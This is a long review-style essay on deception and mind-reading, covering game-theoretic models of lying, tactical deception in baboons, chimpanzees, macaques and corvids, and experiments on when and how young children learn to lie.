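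To gain the extra money, the bettor needs to know something about this particular caller, but a count of past calls would be enough. Counting is slow, though, because an estimate of how often a caller calls is typically still off by about 10 percentage points after 25 bets, and the rate may differ across the many situations in a real game. Brown and Sandholm report that existing methods of exploiting opponents needed too many hands to compete with people except in small games. A player who understood why the caller was timid might do better with less evidence. For example, if the caller were afraid of losing the last of his money, the player could expect him to grow bolder after a big win.

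*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) models how people who reason imperfectly can be exploited. It starts from the Allies' decision in 1944 to feint at Calais and land in Normandy. In a simplified version, an attacker chooses one of two equally valuable places, the defender can guard only one, and the attacker announces a target beforehand. If both sides are fully rational, the defender ignores the announcement, so even a false one deceives nobody. Each side chooses at random, and the attack succeeds half the time.

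Crawford adds attackers who always tell the truth or always lie, and defenders who always believe what they hear or always expect the opposite. A sophisticated attacker can exploit these defenders. If 70 per cent of defenders believe announcements and the rest expect the opposite, an attacker who announces Calais and lands in Normandy succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If only 40 per cent believe them, the attacker should land at Calais as announced, which succeeds 60 per cent of the time. In some versions of the model, sophisticated players exploit the others this way without being fooled themselves.

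An attacker who had made many such announcements could learn which response was more common by counting the results. An attacker who can invade only once has no such record and must judge in advance how the defender will take the announcement. Judging wrongly can be worse than choosing at random. If only 30 per cent of defenders believe what they hear, an attacker who announces Calais and lands in Normandy succeeds 30 per cent of the time, whereas one who picks the landing place by tossing a coin succeeds half the time.

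## Do apes, monkeys and crows deceive by reading minds?

Monkeys and apes seldom get the chance to deceive strangers, because they live for years among the same companions, who can remember a trick and stop falling for it. In a group of chacma baboons, a young male attacked a juvenile, which ran after him screaming. Several adults came over the hill, calling aggressively. The young male stood on his hind legs and stared across the valley. The adults stopped to look in the same direction and did not attack him. The observers searched with binoculars but found no predator or other baboons.

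*Tactical deception in primates* (Whiten and Byrne, 1988) classes a baboon's stare at an empty horizon as tactical deception. An animal deceives tactically when it occasionally uses a normally honest act in a different context, where an individual familiar with the act is likely to misread it, to the deceiver's advantage. Baboons usually stare at the horizon because something is there. The word "tactical" distinguishes such acts from fixed traits like a hoverfly's stripes, which the fly can't change to suit the situation. The tactic has to stay rare, because baboons would soon ignore a companion that kept staring at nothing.

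The young male may have wanted the adults to think there was danger across the valley. Or he may have stared at a real leopard during an earlier chase and found that the chase ended.

### Seventy-five records

A single researcher sees few deceptive acts and may be reluctant to publish them, so Whiten and Byrne sent a questionnaire to 115 primatologists. They kept all 75 records they received, even the doubtful ones, and included the few published cases they could find. They sorted the acts into five classes by what each achieved.

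| Class | What the act does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Keeps something from the target | A gorilla spots a clump of edible vine, sits down and grooms herself until the others have passed, then climbs up to get it |
| Distraction | Draws the target's attention elsewhere | The young baboon stares across the valley |
| Creating an image | Makes the deceiver look harmless or friendly | A gorilla builds six nests in about 40 minutes, moving closer each time to an infant that interests her |
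| Using a social tool | Gets a third animal to act against the target | A young baboon screams as if an adult had attacked it, and a male drives her away from her food |
| Deflection | Turns the target on a third animal | A young macaque sees an older male behind him and attacks a female nearby, and the older male chases her too |

These classes do not show what the deceiver was thinking. To judge that, Whiten and Byrne looked at how closely an act fitted the target's point of view. In one case, recorded by Hans Kummer, a female hamadryas baboon took 20 minutes to shift about two metres, still seated, until she was behind a rock about 50 centimetres high, where she groomed a young male. The group's leader often did not tolerate such grooming. Kummer, watching from a cliff, judged that the leader could see her tail, her back and the top of her head, but not her arms or face, or the young male,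 who sat bent over. Whiten and Byrne conclude that she was adjusting to what the leader could see, and not just moving until she couldn't see him. But if he could not see her face, she probably could not see his, so the simpler explanation may fit as well.

Whiten and Byrne were more cautious about Dandy, a chimpanzee who was displaying his erection to a female when an older male came round the corner. Dandy immediately covered it with his hands. A habit of covering himself whenever an older male appeared would be enough to explain this. Whiten and Byrne thought most of their records were clear cases of deceit, but few established whether the deceiver was thinking about another animal's mind.

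A collection like this also has a bias that more records can't remove. Suppose a coincidence that looks like deception happens once in 2,000 hours of watching. A hundred primatologists who have each watched for 1,000 hours will together have seen about fifty such coincidences, and they are much more likely to remember those than the times a baboon groomed a male and then did nothing else.

In 1990 Byrne and Whiten published a larger catalogue. Its definition of deception, which McNally and Jackson (2013) quote in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, no longer required the act to be rare or the target to be a familiar individual. The additional records made it possible to compare kinds of primate while allowing for how much each had been studied. In the first survey, chimpanzees had appeared in nine of thirteen subclasses of deception and gorillas in only two, perhaps because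 people had watched the chimpanzees more closely. *Cognitive Evolution in Primates* reports that baboons and especially chimpanzees still had disproportionately many records after the adjustment, while lemurs and their close relatives had none. Both monkeys and great apes showed signs of working out what others could see, but the signs that deceivers attributed intentions to others came from great apes.

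It is unclear what these differences reflect. *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004) linked them to the size of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. McNally and Jackson compared 24 species and also scored each on whether it forms coalitions, shares food and helps to raise others' young. Researchers had recorded more deception in species that did more of these things, and neocortex size made no significant difference. McNally and Jackson warn that almost all the records are anecdotes, which observers' expectations may have influenced.

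### How a baboon got the meat

In one anecdote, a male baboon at Gilgil, in Kenya, who did not willingly share meat had caught an antelope. A female who was fond of meat edged up to him and groomed him until he lolled back, then snatched the carcass and ran.

A female baboon was grooming a male when he lay back, and she grabbed his food. She may have been trying to hide her intentions from him, but Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, offers three other explanations. The grooming may have been a coincidence, and she simply took her chance when he lay back. She may instead have learned by association. If she had often got away with snatching food from baboons that were lying down, but not from those that were upright, the sight of one on its back might have been enough to make her grab. Or she may have inferred that it is fairly safe to take food from an animal that is lying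 back, without thinking that such an animal is inattentive.

Whiten and Byrne had raised a similar doubt. A baboon who can't get at the meat may groom the male just because that is what she feels like doing next, and the grooming may happen to relax him. To rule this out, they would want to know whether she groomed him where it would make him loll back, such as under the chin, and whether she waited until he was slow to react.

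A second incident makes the coincidence less likely. The same male killed another antelope, and the same female groomed him, but this time he kept a hand on the carcass. She stopped grooming and chased his favourite female. He hesitated, then went to defend his favourite, and the first female doubled back and took the antelope. A rule about animals lying on their backs does not explain this. Heyes could suggest a second rule, that males leave their food when someone attacks their favourite female, but then the baboon would have had to learn each trick separately.

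Bennett (1988), in *Thoughts about Thoughts*, a reply to Whiten and Byrne, explains why a sequel like this is better evidence of intention than a single brilliant act. If nothing in an animal's past connects what it does with the result, its success is luck or a miracle. The evidence is better if the animal often brings about the same result, by many different movements and in response to many different clues. Two routes to the same male's meat are a small step in that direction, but they are evidence only that the baboon was trying to get him away from the meat. Bennett treats whether she expected to do this by changing what was in his mind as a further question, and he thinks most of the anecdotes are weak evidence that she or any other animal did.

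### Four chimpanzees and two trainers

An experiment can rule out coincidence by repeating the situation. In Woodruff and Premack's experiment, the trainer searched whichever container the chimpanzee seemed to indicate by pointing, looking or turning its body. One trainer wore white and kept any food he found. After 120 trials, all four chimpanzees reliably sent him to an empty container. This was functional deception, since it misled him and earned them a reward. But over 120 trials, the chimpanzees also had many chances to learn a rule about white clothes. Whiten and Byrne quote Dennett's complaint that the repetition that makes such a result reliable also lets sceptics attribute it to training.

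One way round this is to train animals in one situation and test them in another, but the test has to be short, or they may learn during it. In a 1990 experiment by Povinelli and colleagues, chimpanzees had to choose between the advice of a trainer who had hidden some food and that of a trainer who had been out of the room. Two of the four chimpanzees quickly learned to follow the trainer who had hidden the food. The researchers then had a third person hide the food while both trainers stayed in the room, one with a paper bag over their head. The chimpanzees did about as well as before over the 30 trials of this test, but they were only guessing at the start, so they had probably learned a new rule about paper bags.

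### Competing for food

Povinelli and Timothy Eddy (1996) let chimpanzees choose which of two people to beg from. They preferred someone facing them to someone whose back was turned, but at first they begged as readily from a person with a bucket over the head as from one who could see them. Critics replied that chimpanzees usually compete for food rather than ask for it, and might do better in a contest.

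In a 2000 experiment, Brian Hare, Josep Call, Bryan Agnetta and Michael Tomasello had a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee compete for food. They put the two animals behind doors on opposite sides of an enclosure and gave the subordinate a small head start, so that it had to choose before the dominant reached the food. Subordinates preferred food that a barrier hid from the dominant. Nobody had trained them to do this, and it let them eat without a fight.

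In a second series, published in 2001, Hare, Call and Tomasello put all the food out of the dominant's sight and varied whether the dominant had watched someone hide it. Subordinates more often took food that the dominant had not seen hidden. This suggested that they tracked what their rival knew as well as what it could see at the time.

Some replies concerned the facts. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli could not reproduce the first result in 2002, but Bräuer, Call and Tomasello did in 2007 after placing the pieces of food further apart. In *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (2008), Call and Tomasello judged that there was solid evidence that chimpanzees understand what others want, see and know, but no evidence that they understand false beliefs. If they are right, a chimpanzee might deliberately keep a rival ignorant but could not set out to mislead it.

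### The observables problem

Other critics accepted the results but disputed the interpretation. A chimpanzee must rely on observable cues, such as the direction of a rival's gaze, to judge what the rival sees, and it might respond to those cues without any concept of seeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "logical problem", and it applies to any experiment in which an observable cue accompanies the mental state.

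Bennett had already suggested that a baboon who keeps a rock between herself and the leader may not be thinking about what he sees. He thought many animals may have a physical notion of line of sight, based on how near another animal is and whether anything is in the way. Similarly, a predator can stay downwind of its prey without thinking about what the prey smells.

Heyes imagines that Povinelli and Eddy's chimpanzees had done perfectly and, from the first trial, had begged only from people whose eyes were open and turned towards them. Even this would show only that chimpanzees use eyes to decide whom to beg from, not whether they do so because they think that eyes see or because they have a tendency, learned or inborn, to beg from visible eyes.

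Heyes also proposed an experiment that could rule out learned behavioural cues. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles that look the same from a distance except for the colour of their frames. It can see through one pair but not the other. It then meets people wearing each pair. It has never watched anyone wearing either pair, so it can't have learned how the wearers behave. If it treats the person in the opaque pair as unable to see, it must be using its own experience of wearing them.

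According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has carried out exactly this experiment, but Karg and colleagues (2015) ran a similar test on chimpanzees using coloured boxes, with positive results. Kristin Andrews had already objected that a chimpanzee might instead learn from the goggles that whoever wears the opaque pair can't do much. It would then expect a rival wearing them to miss the food, without thinking about whether the rival can see.

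This objection is hard to answer, because seeing something is largely a matter of being able to act on it. But it differs somewhat from the original complaint. A chimpanzee that found it could not do things in opaque goggles, and expected a rival to be limited in the same way, would have no list of which cues lead to which outcomes for that rival. It would be predicting the rival's behaviour from a state both animals could be in, which is much of what a model of another's mind is for.

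### Birds that hide food

Crows and their relatives, the corvids, hide food to eat later and steal what others have hidden. In 2001 Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton reported that western scrub jays protect their stores against birds that have watched them. Jays that had hidden food in front of another jay later moved much of it to new places when they were alone, which they seldom did if they had hidden it in private. Only jays that had themselves stolen from other jays moved their food after being watched.

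The two groups of jays differed in whether they had stolen food, so losing food could not have taught them to move it. The birds may have used their own experience as thieves to predict what a watcher would do. Van der Vaart and colleagues (2012) offered a simpler explanation, using a computer model of a jay that has no theory of mind but hides more food when stressed, as it might be after meeting a rival. The simulated jay matched many of the real birds' results. Thom and Clayton (2013) replied with experiments in which stress did not explain why jays moved food.

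However, a watching jay is an observable cue. Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Cameron Buckner (2016) removed that cue in an experiment with ravens. When ravens could see a rival through a window between two rooms, they hid their food faster and went back less often to improve the hiding place than when a cover blocked the window. The ravens then learned to look through a peephole in the cover, and used it to find food that a person was hiding next door. In the test, the window was covered and a recording of another raven played in the next room, where there was no bird. The ravens hid their food as if a rival were watching when the peephole was open, but not when it was closed.

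No head or eyes were in view, so the ravens could not have been following a rival's gaze. They had learned what a peephole is for by looking through one, not by losing food to a bird on the other side. A sceptic can still say that an open peephole resembles an open window, so a raven that is wary of windows when it hears a rival will be wary of peepholes too. This assumes the bird treats a small hole like a large window because both let a rival look through. The difference between such a bird and one that understands it may be watched is less clear than it was in the line-of-gaze explanation.

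### Apes watching a man in a gorilla suit

None of these experiments tests whether an animal understands that others can be wrong. Apes can't answer a question about where Sally will look for her ball, so Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues (2016) recorded where chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans looked while watching films.

In one film the apes watched, a person in a gorilla suit ("King Kong") hits a man on the back and hides in one of two haystacks. While the man is away fetching a long stick, King Kong moves to the other haystack and then leaves. The man comes back to beat the haystacks. An ape that expected him to go where King Kong really is would have no reason to look at either haystack, but an ape that followed his false belief should look at the one where he last saw King Kong. A second film used a stone and two boxes. When the results of both films were combined,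 the apes tended to look first at the place where the man wrongly believed King Kong or the stone to be.

If this result is sound, Call and Tomasello's 2008 conclusion would need changing, but there are two kinds of doubt about it. The first concerns the explanation. An ape might expect people to return to where they last saw something, which is close to Josef Perner's rule for passing the test without a concept of belief. Heyes argues that general processes of attention and memory, which she calls "submentalizing", could explain where the apes looked. Simple artificial neural networks can also pass some nonverbal false-belief tests, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, although they lack much of what researchers suppose people and apes share.

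The other doubt is whether such looks are a reliable measure. Krupenye and Kano took their method from studies of two-year-olds, and several later attempts to repeat similar infant studies have failed. In a 2019 follow-up, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues combined the films with the idea behind the goggles. Apes first handled a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. Some found that they could see through it up close, and others found that they could not. All the apes then watched a film in which someone moved an object while a man stood behind such a barrier. Only the apes whose own barrier had been opaque looked at the place where he would wrongly expect the object to be.

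This makes an explanation by attention and memory less plausible, because the apes all saw the same events in the film. The method's reliability is still unsettled, since largely the same researchers carried out both studies. Even if the apes expected the man to search the wrong haystack, they only looked and did not try to send him there.

In a 2025 experiment by Luke Townrow and Krupenye, three bonobos watched someone put a treat under one of several cups. A person opposite either saw this too or had their view blocked by a barrier. That person then asked where the treat was and waited before choosing a cup. If they found the treat, the bonobo got it. The bonobos pointed more often, and sooner, when the person had not seen where the treat went.

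The bonobos were helping rather than deceiving, but an animal that can tell who is ignorant of something knows whom it is worth hiding it from. The observables problem applies here too, though it is less serious. The barrier was in plain view, and the bonobos might have learned to point whenever one had blocked a person's view. The experiment tested only three bonobos, all used to people, so we can infer little from it about how bonobos in general treat one another.

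### Macaques that keep their distance

Deception can work well without mind-reading. In many groups of macaques, the highest-ranking (alpha) male attacks other males he catches mating. In *Tactical deception to hide sexual behaviour*, Overduin-de Vries, Spruijt and colleagues (2015) studied how the others avoid him in two captive groups of rhesus macaques and two of long-tailed macaques. They put screens in the outdoor enclosures and moved most of the screens from day to day, so that the animals could not simply learn that one spot was safe.

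If females and lower-ranking males understood what the alpha male could see, they should have gone behind a screen. Of their 965 sexual encounters, only 14 took place near one, six on the side hidden from the alpha male and eight in his view. In one rhesus group, large opaque screens stayed in the enclosure for a month, and one of 25 encounters took place at the screens.

The rhesus macaques used distance instead. Both females and lower-ranking males were further from the alpha male during sexual behaviour than at other times. The researchers called this tactical deception because the males were further away than usual, too. Lower-ranking males already tended to stay further from him than females did, so if the females had merely gone to the males, only the females' distance would have increased. Overduin-de Vries and colleagues explain that a macaque could learn to do this from experience,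 because fewer encounters end in an attack when the alpha male is far away.

Macaques may still be able to take another's perspective. Earlier experiments provide some evidence that long-tailed macaques can, and a pair that moves far enough away may not need a screen to hide behind. But these macaques needed only a rule about distance to hide their mating from the animal most likely to stop it.

Monkeys may also give false alarms. The Scientist's *Can monkeys mislead* describes how monkeys feeding on bananas gave alarm calls when there was no predator, which scared their competitors off the feeding platforms. They did this more when the bananas were on only one or two platforms, which increased competition, but the total amount of food made no difference. One researcher said this looked like tactical deception, but that there was no way to know whether the monkeys meant to deceive.

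### Learning from a lucky accident

Sceptics and believers agree that functional deception is common. Heyes writes that many species, including non-primates, plainly mislead one another, and disputes only that they do so in order to make another animal ignorant or mistaken. Byrne has since moved towards the sceptics on most of the records he and Whiten collected. In *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective* (2018), he points out that tactics vary between individuals of one species, so they are unlikely to be inherited. He thinks most of them can be explained as learning from natural coincidences, by animals that know a great deal about their companions and need only a few trials.

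The young baboon that screamed at a feeding adult could have learned its trick this way. Suppose an adult had once really attacked it beside some food. It screamed, a male drove the adult away, and the youngster was left alone with the food. The next time an adult was feeding, the youngster screamed again. To do this well, it would have to know who was likely to help it and whom he could chase off, but it would not need to know that its rescuer was mistaken.

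Byrne makes more of an exception for apes. He thinks they understand others' behaviour well enough to pass theory-of-mind tests that need no language, but that they do this by grasping how actions are organised and what they lead to, without the full understanding of minds that adult humans have.

A trick is harder to explain by coincidence when an animal prepares it in advance. Osvath and Karvonen (2012), in *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee*, observed Santino, a chimpanzee at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden who for years had gathered stones in the morning to throw at visitors later in the day. At the start of the 2010 season, he made three aggressive displays at the first group, and each time the guide moved them back before he could throw. When the group returned about three hours later, he strolled towards them without displaying, carrying two lumps of concrete.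 He stopped to pick an apple out of the moat and took a bite, then threw them from close range.

The next day the visitors again backed away from Santino's displays. After they had gone, he carried a heap of hay from indoors to a place near where visitors stood, and the researchers found a projectile under it. Hiding projectiles under hay or behind logs became his preferred method, and it let him throw before the crowd had time to retreat.

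The visitors were not there when Santino fetched the hay, so he could not have been responding to their gaze or posture. Osvath and Karvonen conclude that he could represent how people would behave in the future, but not that he thought about what the visitors would believe, and they point out that tactical deception often doesn't require such thought. Santino had seen that visitors retreat from a chimpanzee that displays with stones in his hand, so he could have worked out that they would stay put if they saw neither stones nor a display, without considering that they would think they were safe. His trick is evidence that a new deception can depend on predicting what the target will do, but it doesn't show whether he needed any idea of what the target would think.

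## Do children have to understand false beliefs before they can lie?

Unlike apes, three-year-olds can tell an experimenter where they expect someone to look for an object, or whether they did something forbidden, so researchers can compare how well children understand false beliefs with how often they lie. Children usually begin to pass the false-belief task at about four, so if lying required understanding false beliefs, they should start lying at about that age. Many say false things to get their way a year or two earlier, and researchers disagree about what these children are doing.

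### "Did you peek?"

In one common test, an adult plays the sound of a hidden toy, such as a dog's bark, and the child guesses what the toy is. The adult then hides a new toy, tells the child not to peek, and leaves the room or turns away. The adult later asks, "Did you peek?" A child who peeked can confess or lie, so the test shows whether children lie without anyone suggesting it.

Angela Evans and Kang Lee gave this test to 65 two- and three-year-olds, and four in five peeked. About a quarter of the two-year-olds lied about it, as did 90 per cent of the children over 43 months (Jarrett, 2013, *Lying is common at age two, becomes the norm by three*). Of all the peekers, 40 per cent lied, according to CTV News' *Kids learn to lie as young as two*. Rates for older children vary between experiments. Lee told the University of Toronto that more than 90 per cent of children lie after the age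 of four. In the research reviewed in *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds* (Białecka-Pikul, Białek and colleagues, 2022), the rate is 50 to 60 per cent among four-year-olds and passes 80 per cent only after five.

The figure for two-year-olds is hard to interpret, because a child who answered at random would deny peeking half the time. To judge whether a two-year-old's "no" is meaningful, researchers also need answers from children who did not peek. Evans and Lee had only 13 such children, but Białecka-Pikul and colleagues had 163, out of 252 Polish two-and-a-half-year-olds. Of the 125 non-peekers who answered the question, 65 said that they had peeked. Of the 37 peekers who answered, 12 said that they had not. The children thus said "no" 48 per cent of the time when it was true and 32 per cent of the time when it was false, a difference small enough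 to be due to chance. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues suggest that children this young tend to agree with whatever an adult asks, and that their denials are probably not deliberate lies.

They also note that, to lie in this test, a child has to be impulsive enough to peek yet, moments later, controlled enough to hide it. Six months earlier, the researchers had put a crisp under a transparent cup and asked the same children to wait 90 seconds for it. Those who later peeked had waited 47 seconds on average, and those who did not peek had waited 73. But the peekers who lied had shown no more self-control than those who confessed.

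Yeter, Kooi and colleagues, in *It takes one to know one*, report a suggestion by some researchers that a child's "no" can mean "I wish I had not peeked", and so may not be a claim about what happened. Very young children may also find it hard to say something they know to be false, whatever their reason. *Young children's emerging ability to make false statements* (2016) calls the ability to do so a necessary precursor to lying that researchers had largely neglected.

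Random answers can't explain why 80 or 90 per cent of older peekers deny peeking. But the children could be following a behaviour rule, such as saying no when a grown-up asks whether they did something naughty. A girl who has eaten a sweet may have learned that "yes" leads to a scolding and "no" often doesn't, without considering what her father will believe. Even if she is thinking about his mind, she may only want to keep him ignorant.

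### Giving the game away

Many children who deny peeking at the toy then reveal that they did by naming it correctly when the adult asks what they think it is, although they could hardly have guessed. Researchers call this semantic leakage. Yeter and colleagues illustrate it with a story in which a mother finds a half-eaten apple in her bed and asks her sons who put something there. Peter says he did not put anything in her bed. Tom says he did not put an apple there, but his mother has not mentioned an apple.

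Yeter and colleagues summarise the three stages of lying that Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee proposed in 2008. From about two, some children deny what they have done but may not intend to deceive anyone. Between three and four, children begin trying to look honest when they lie, though most who deny peeking at a hidden toy still name it when asked what it is. Between six and eight, they get better at keeping the rest of their story consistent with the lie. The ages differ somewhat between accounts, and Białecka-Pikul and colleagues put the start of the last stage after seven.

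Experiments have linked denial to first-order belief attribution and keeping a consistent story to second-order attribution. The second link makes sense because a child who denies peeking at a toy and then pretends not to know what it is has to manage what the adult thinks she knows. Most five-year-olds fail second-order tasks, and children under five often name the toy. But keeping a story consistent also takes memory and self-control, and a child who has been caught once after naming the toy could simply learn to say "I don't know" after every denial.

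Understanding belief also seems to help children notice other people's slips. Yeter and colleagues told the apple story to 128 Dutch-speaking children aged 4 to 14, and 73 per cent identified Tom as the culprit by referring to what he had let slip. Those who passed a first-order false-belief question did better, even after the researchers allowed for age.

### A sticker under one of two cups

The other main test is a hide-and-seek game. The child hides a sticker under one of two cups while an experimenter closes her eyes. The experimenter then asks where it is and always looks under the cup the child indicates. She keeps the sticker if she finds it, and otherwise the child keeps it.

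To win this game, a child has to indicate a specific wrong place, and just saying no isn't enough. The game is therefore better than the peeking test at showing whether children can give false information rather than hold back the truth. But children also learn from each round what works, as the chimpanzees that learned to send a trainer in white to the empty container may have done.

Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, played ten rounds of the game with 97 Chinese children aged 46 months on average, and repeated it about four and eight months later. At the first session, the children misled the experimenter in an average of 4.55 rounds. The scores varied so widely (standard deviation 4.56) that most children must have lied either nearly every time or hardly ever. They were not pointing at random, because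 nearly nine in ten children would then have scored between three and seven.

Only 10 per cent of the children passed a false-belief question at that session. Even if they had all lied in every round, they would have contributed only 1 to the average of 4.55, so the children who failed must have averaged nearly four lies each. By the third session, 51 per cent passed and the average had risen to 8.43 lies, so those who failed must have averaged at least 6.8. Some of them probably understood more than they showed, since a single question about a story can underestimate a child. But false-belief understanding could be necessary for lying in this game only if a great many of the children who failed the question had it.

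The same calculation applies to knowledge access, the understanding that someone may not know a fact that you know. A third of the children passed a question about this at the first session. Those who failed must have told an average of at least 1.9 lies each. So some children may have misled the experimenter without understanding, at least in a form they could express, that she did not know where the sticker was.

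Children may also be able to lie but choose not to. In *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the same game with 109 children but told them that any prizes would go to another child, who could not come. Three-year-olds lied in an average of 1.66 rounds out of ten, four-year-olds in 4.97 and five-year-olds in 6.70. The children who had lied 4.55 times on average to win stickers for themselves were only about two months older than these three-year-olds. They were different groups of children, but the gap suggests that children may fail to lie in such games partly because the prize doesn't interest them.

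### What parents see at home

Laboratory games cover a small part of what children do. Hoicka, Prouten and Matthews (2026), in *The early deception survey (EDS)*, asked parents about deception in everyday life. In the first of five studies, 130 parents reported 16 types of deception in children under 47 months, the earliest at 8 months. The researchers then tested the resulting survey on samples of 167 and 382, and found that its 16 items seemed to measure a single trait. They predicted that a quarter of children deceive in at least one way by 10 months, half by 16 months, three quarters by two years and nearly all by 38 months.

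The University of Bristol's *Research shows some babies can grasp art of deception* reports that two-year-olds hide things, pretend not to hear when told to tidy up, or shake their heads when asked whether they have eaten the chocolate. Three-year-olds exaggerate how many peas they have eaten, blame a ghost for the missing chocolate, or say that a brother hit them without mentioning that they hit him first. They also tell people to "Look over there!" while they do something forbidden, much as the young baboon distracted the adults by staring across the valley.

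The survey measured both whether children understood deception and whether they deceived others, which are easy to confuse in accounts of the results. The University of Bristol reports that a quarter of children start to understand deception by 10 months and half by 17 months, but Hoicka and colleagues' predicted ages are for engaging in it. The more parents deceived their children, the more deception they said the children understood. Most parents said they did not encourage deception, but those who did reported that their children both understood and engaged in more of it.

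All these reports depend on how parents interpret what they see. A two-year-old who goes on playing when his father says it is time to tidy up may be pretending not to hear, or may be absorbed in the game. Two parents of the same child largely agreed, but they may have told each other the same stories. Parents and nursery staff agreed poorly, though Hoicka and colleagues could compare them for only ten children. Younger and less educated parents gave their children higher scores. Among 85 children, the survey results were also unrelated to performance in laboratory tests of deception. Parents may misread their children, or laboratory tasks such as pointing to the wrong cup may have little in common with everyday deception such as hiding under the table to eat sweets.

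The survey is therefore good evidence that children do things that look deceptive to their parents long before they pass a false-belief task, but weak evidence about what they are thinking. Hoicka and her colleagues based their list of deceptive acts partly on deception in animals such as chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and birds. A child can do many of the things on such a list just by following a rule about what gets results.

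### What a small correlation allows

If false-belief understanding were useful but not essential, children who had more of it should lie somewhat more often or more successfully. Two reviews found this. *Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) combined 81 studies of 7,826 children aged 2 to 14 and found a correlation of 0.23 between lying and theory of mind. *Theory of mind, executive function, and lying in children* (Sai, Shang and colleagues, 2021) combined 47 papers with 5,099 participants aged 2 to 19 and found a correlation of 0.17. It also found a correlation of 0.13 between lying and executive function, the skills people use to control their attention and actions.

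Suppose that 50 children pass a false-belief task and 50 fail, and that half of those who pass tell a lie. If nobody could lie without passing, none of the others would lie, and the correlation would be

(25 × 50 − 25 × 0) / √(50 × 50 × 25 × 75) ≈ 0.58

The correlation would be 0.23 if 14 of the 50 children who failed also lied, and 0.17 if about 17 did. On these figures, children who pass are more likely to lie than those who fail, but passing is a poor predictor of lying.

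A small correlation does not disprove that children must understand false beliefs before they can lie, however. Children sometimes pass or fail a test by luck, which makes any real relationship look weaker. Many of the older children in these reviews would also have passed a first-order task easily, and a test that almost everybody passes can't explain differences in their lying. Children who fail the test but still lie are stronger evidence against the requirement than the small correlation is.

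Lee and Imuta found that children's theory of mind was most strongly linked to keeping up a lie and most weakly linked to telling one spontaneously. The link did not differ significantly between selfish and kind lies, or between children from individualist and collectivist cultures. Sai and colleagues found that executive function was also more closely related to keeping up a lie than to telling the initial one. A denial can succeed even if the child has no idea what the adult knows, but a child who has to answer further questions needs to work out which answers fit the lie.

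Lying was also more strongly linked to first-order than to second-order belief attribution. This counts against definitions of lying under which a liar must think about what the hearer believes the liar believes. If every lie required that, second-order tasks should best distinguish liars from truth-tellers.

A correlation between understanding other minds and lying doesn't show which leads to the other. To investigate this, Zhao and colleagues tested the same children three times, controlling for age and vocabulary. Children who understood at the first session that other people can want different things lied more at the second. Children who understood at the second session that others may not know what they themselves know tended to lie more at the third, as did those with better self-control, though both results fell just short of statistical significance. False-belief understanding at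 the first or second session did not predict lying at the next.

This fits the idea that early lies depend on simpler abilities, but the evidence is thin. So few children passed the false-belief question at first that the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect. The result for desires depends on about nine children, because the other 91 per cent already understood that other people want different things. An earlier study by Talwar and colleagues, which also followed children over time, found no relation between lying and either theory of mind or executive function, but its participants were already more than four and a half when it began. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with prizes for another child, false-belief understanding was associated with more lying after the researchers allowed for age.

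### Teaching honest children to lie

In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015), Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues tested whether theory of mind leads children to lie by training some children in it and seeing whether they then lied. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, the researchers first used a hide-and-seek game to find 42 children of about three who told the truth in all ten rounds, even though this meant losing a sticker they wanted. They then randomly assigned the children to training in theory of mind or in reasoning about quantities.

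The training in theory of mind consisted of six sessions, one every other day. In one task, a trainer showed the children a pencil box that turned out to contain something other than pencils, and asked what another person would think was in it. The children who had this training became better at answering such questions and lied more in the hide-and-seek game than the others. The difference lasted for more than a month.

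The random assignment makes this strong evidence that something in the training caused children to lie, but the Association for Psychological Science notes that the findings don't show which components were responsible. The training may have worked by teaching children what a false belief is. But it may also have given them the idea of fooling people, since a child who expects pencils and finds something else learns that people can be fooled.

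The summary of the experiment overstates the evidence when it describes the children as originally "unable to lie". Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, point out that Ding and colleagues repeated the game on six consecutive days after the training, and that lying kept increasing in both groups. The control children lied more even though their scores on the theory-of-mind tasks had not improved. Training thus led children to lie sooner, but others began to lie simply by playing the game.

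Ding, Heyman and colleagues (2018), in *Young children discover how to deceive in 10 days*, tested whether even younger children, averaging 34.7 months old, could work out how to deceive on their own. The children played ten rounds of a game a day for ten days. As Heyman explains, a child who indicated the right cup won a treat for the experimenter, and a child who indicated the wrong one won it for themselves. At first the children showed little or no ability to deceive, but by the tenth day most had discovered how and were deceiving systematically to win. Children with better theory of mind and executive function tended to discover it sooner.

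A hundred rounds is close to the 120 trials that Woodruff and Premack's chimpanzees had, so many of these children could have learned by trial and error which response earned a treat. The children with better theory of mind may have learned faster because they could see why pointing to the wrong cup would work. But children who learn quickly in general would also tend to do well on both the theory-of-mind tasks and the game. Heinrich and Liszkowski (2021), in *Three-year-olds' spontaneous lying in a novel interaction-based paradigm*, note that it is unclear whether children who had practised the game would lie in a new situation.

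Learning to deceive may also improve children's understanding of minds. Zhao and colleagues cite another experiment by Ding's group, in which training children to deceive improved their theory of mind and executive function. This is plausible, because a child who points to the empty cup then watches an adult look there for the sticker, and can learn from this about false belief. If so, part of the correlation between lying and theory of mind may come from children who first deceived someone by chance and then learned why it worked. Zhao and colleagues' own results don't support this, however. The children who lied more at the second session later made less progress in predicting how someone with a mistaken belief would feel. This result is surprising, and the researchers want to see it repeated before anyone relies on it.

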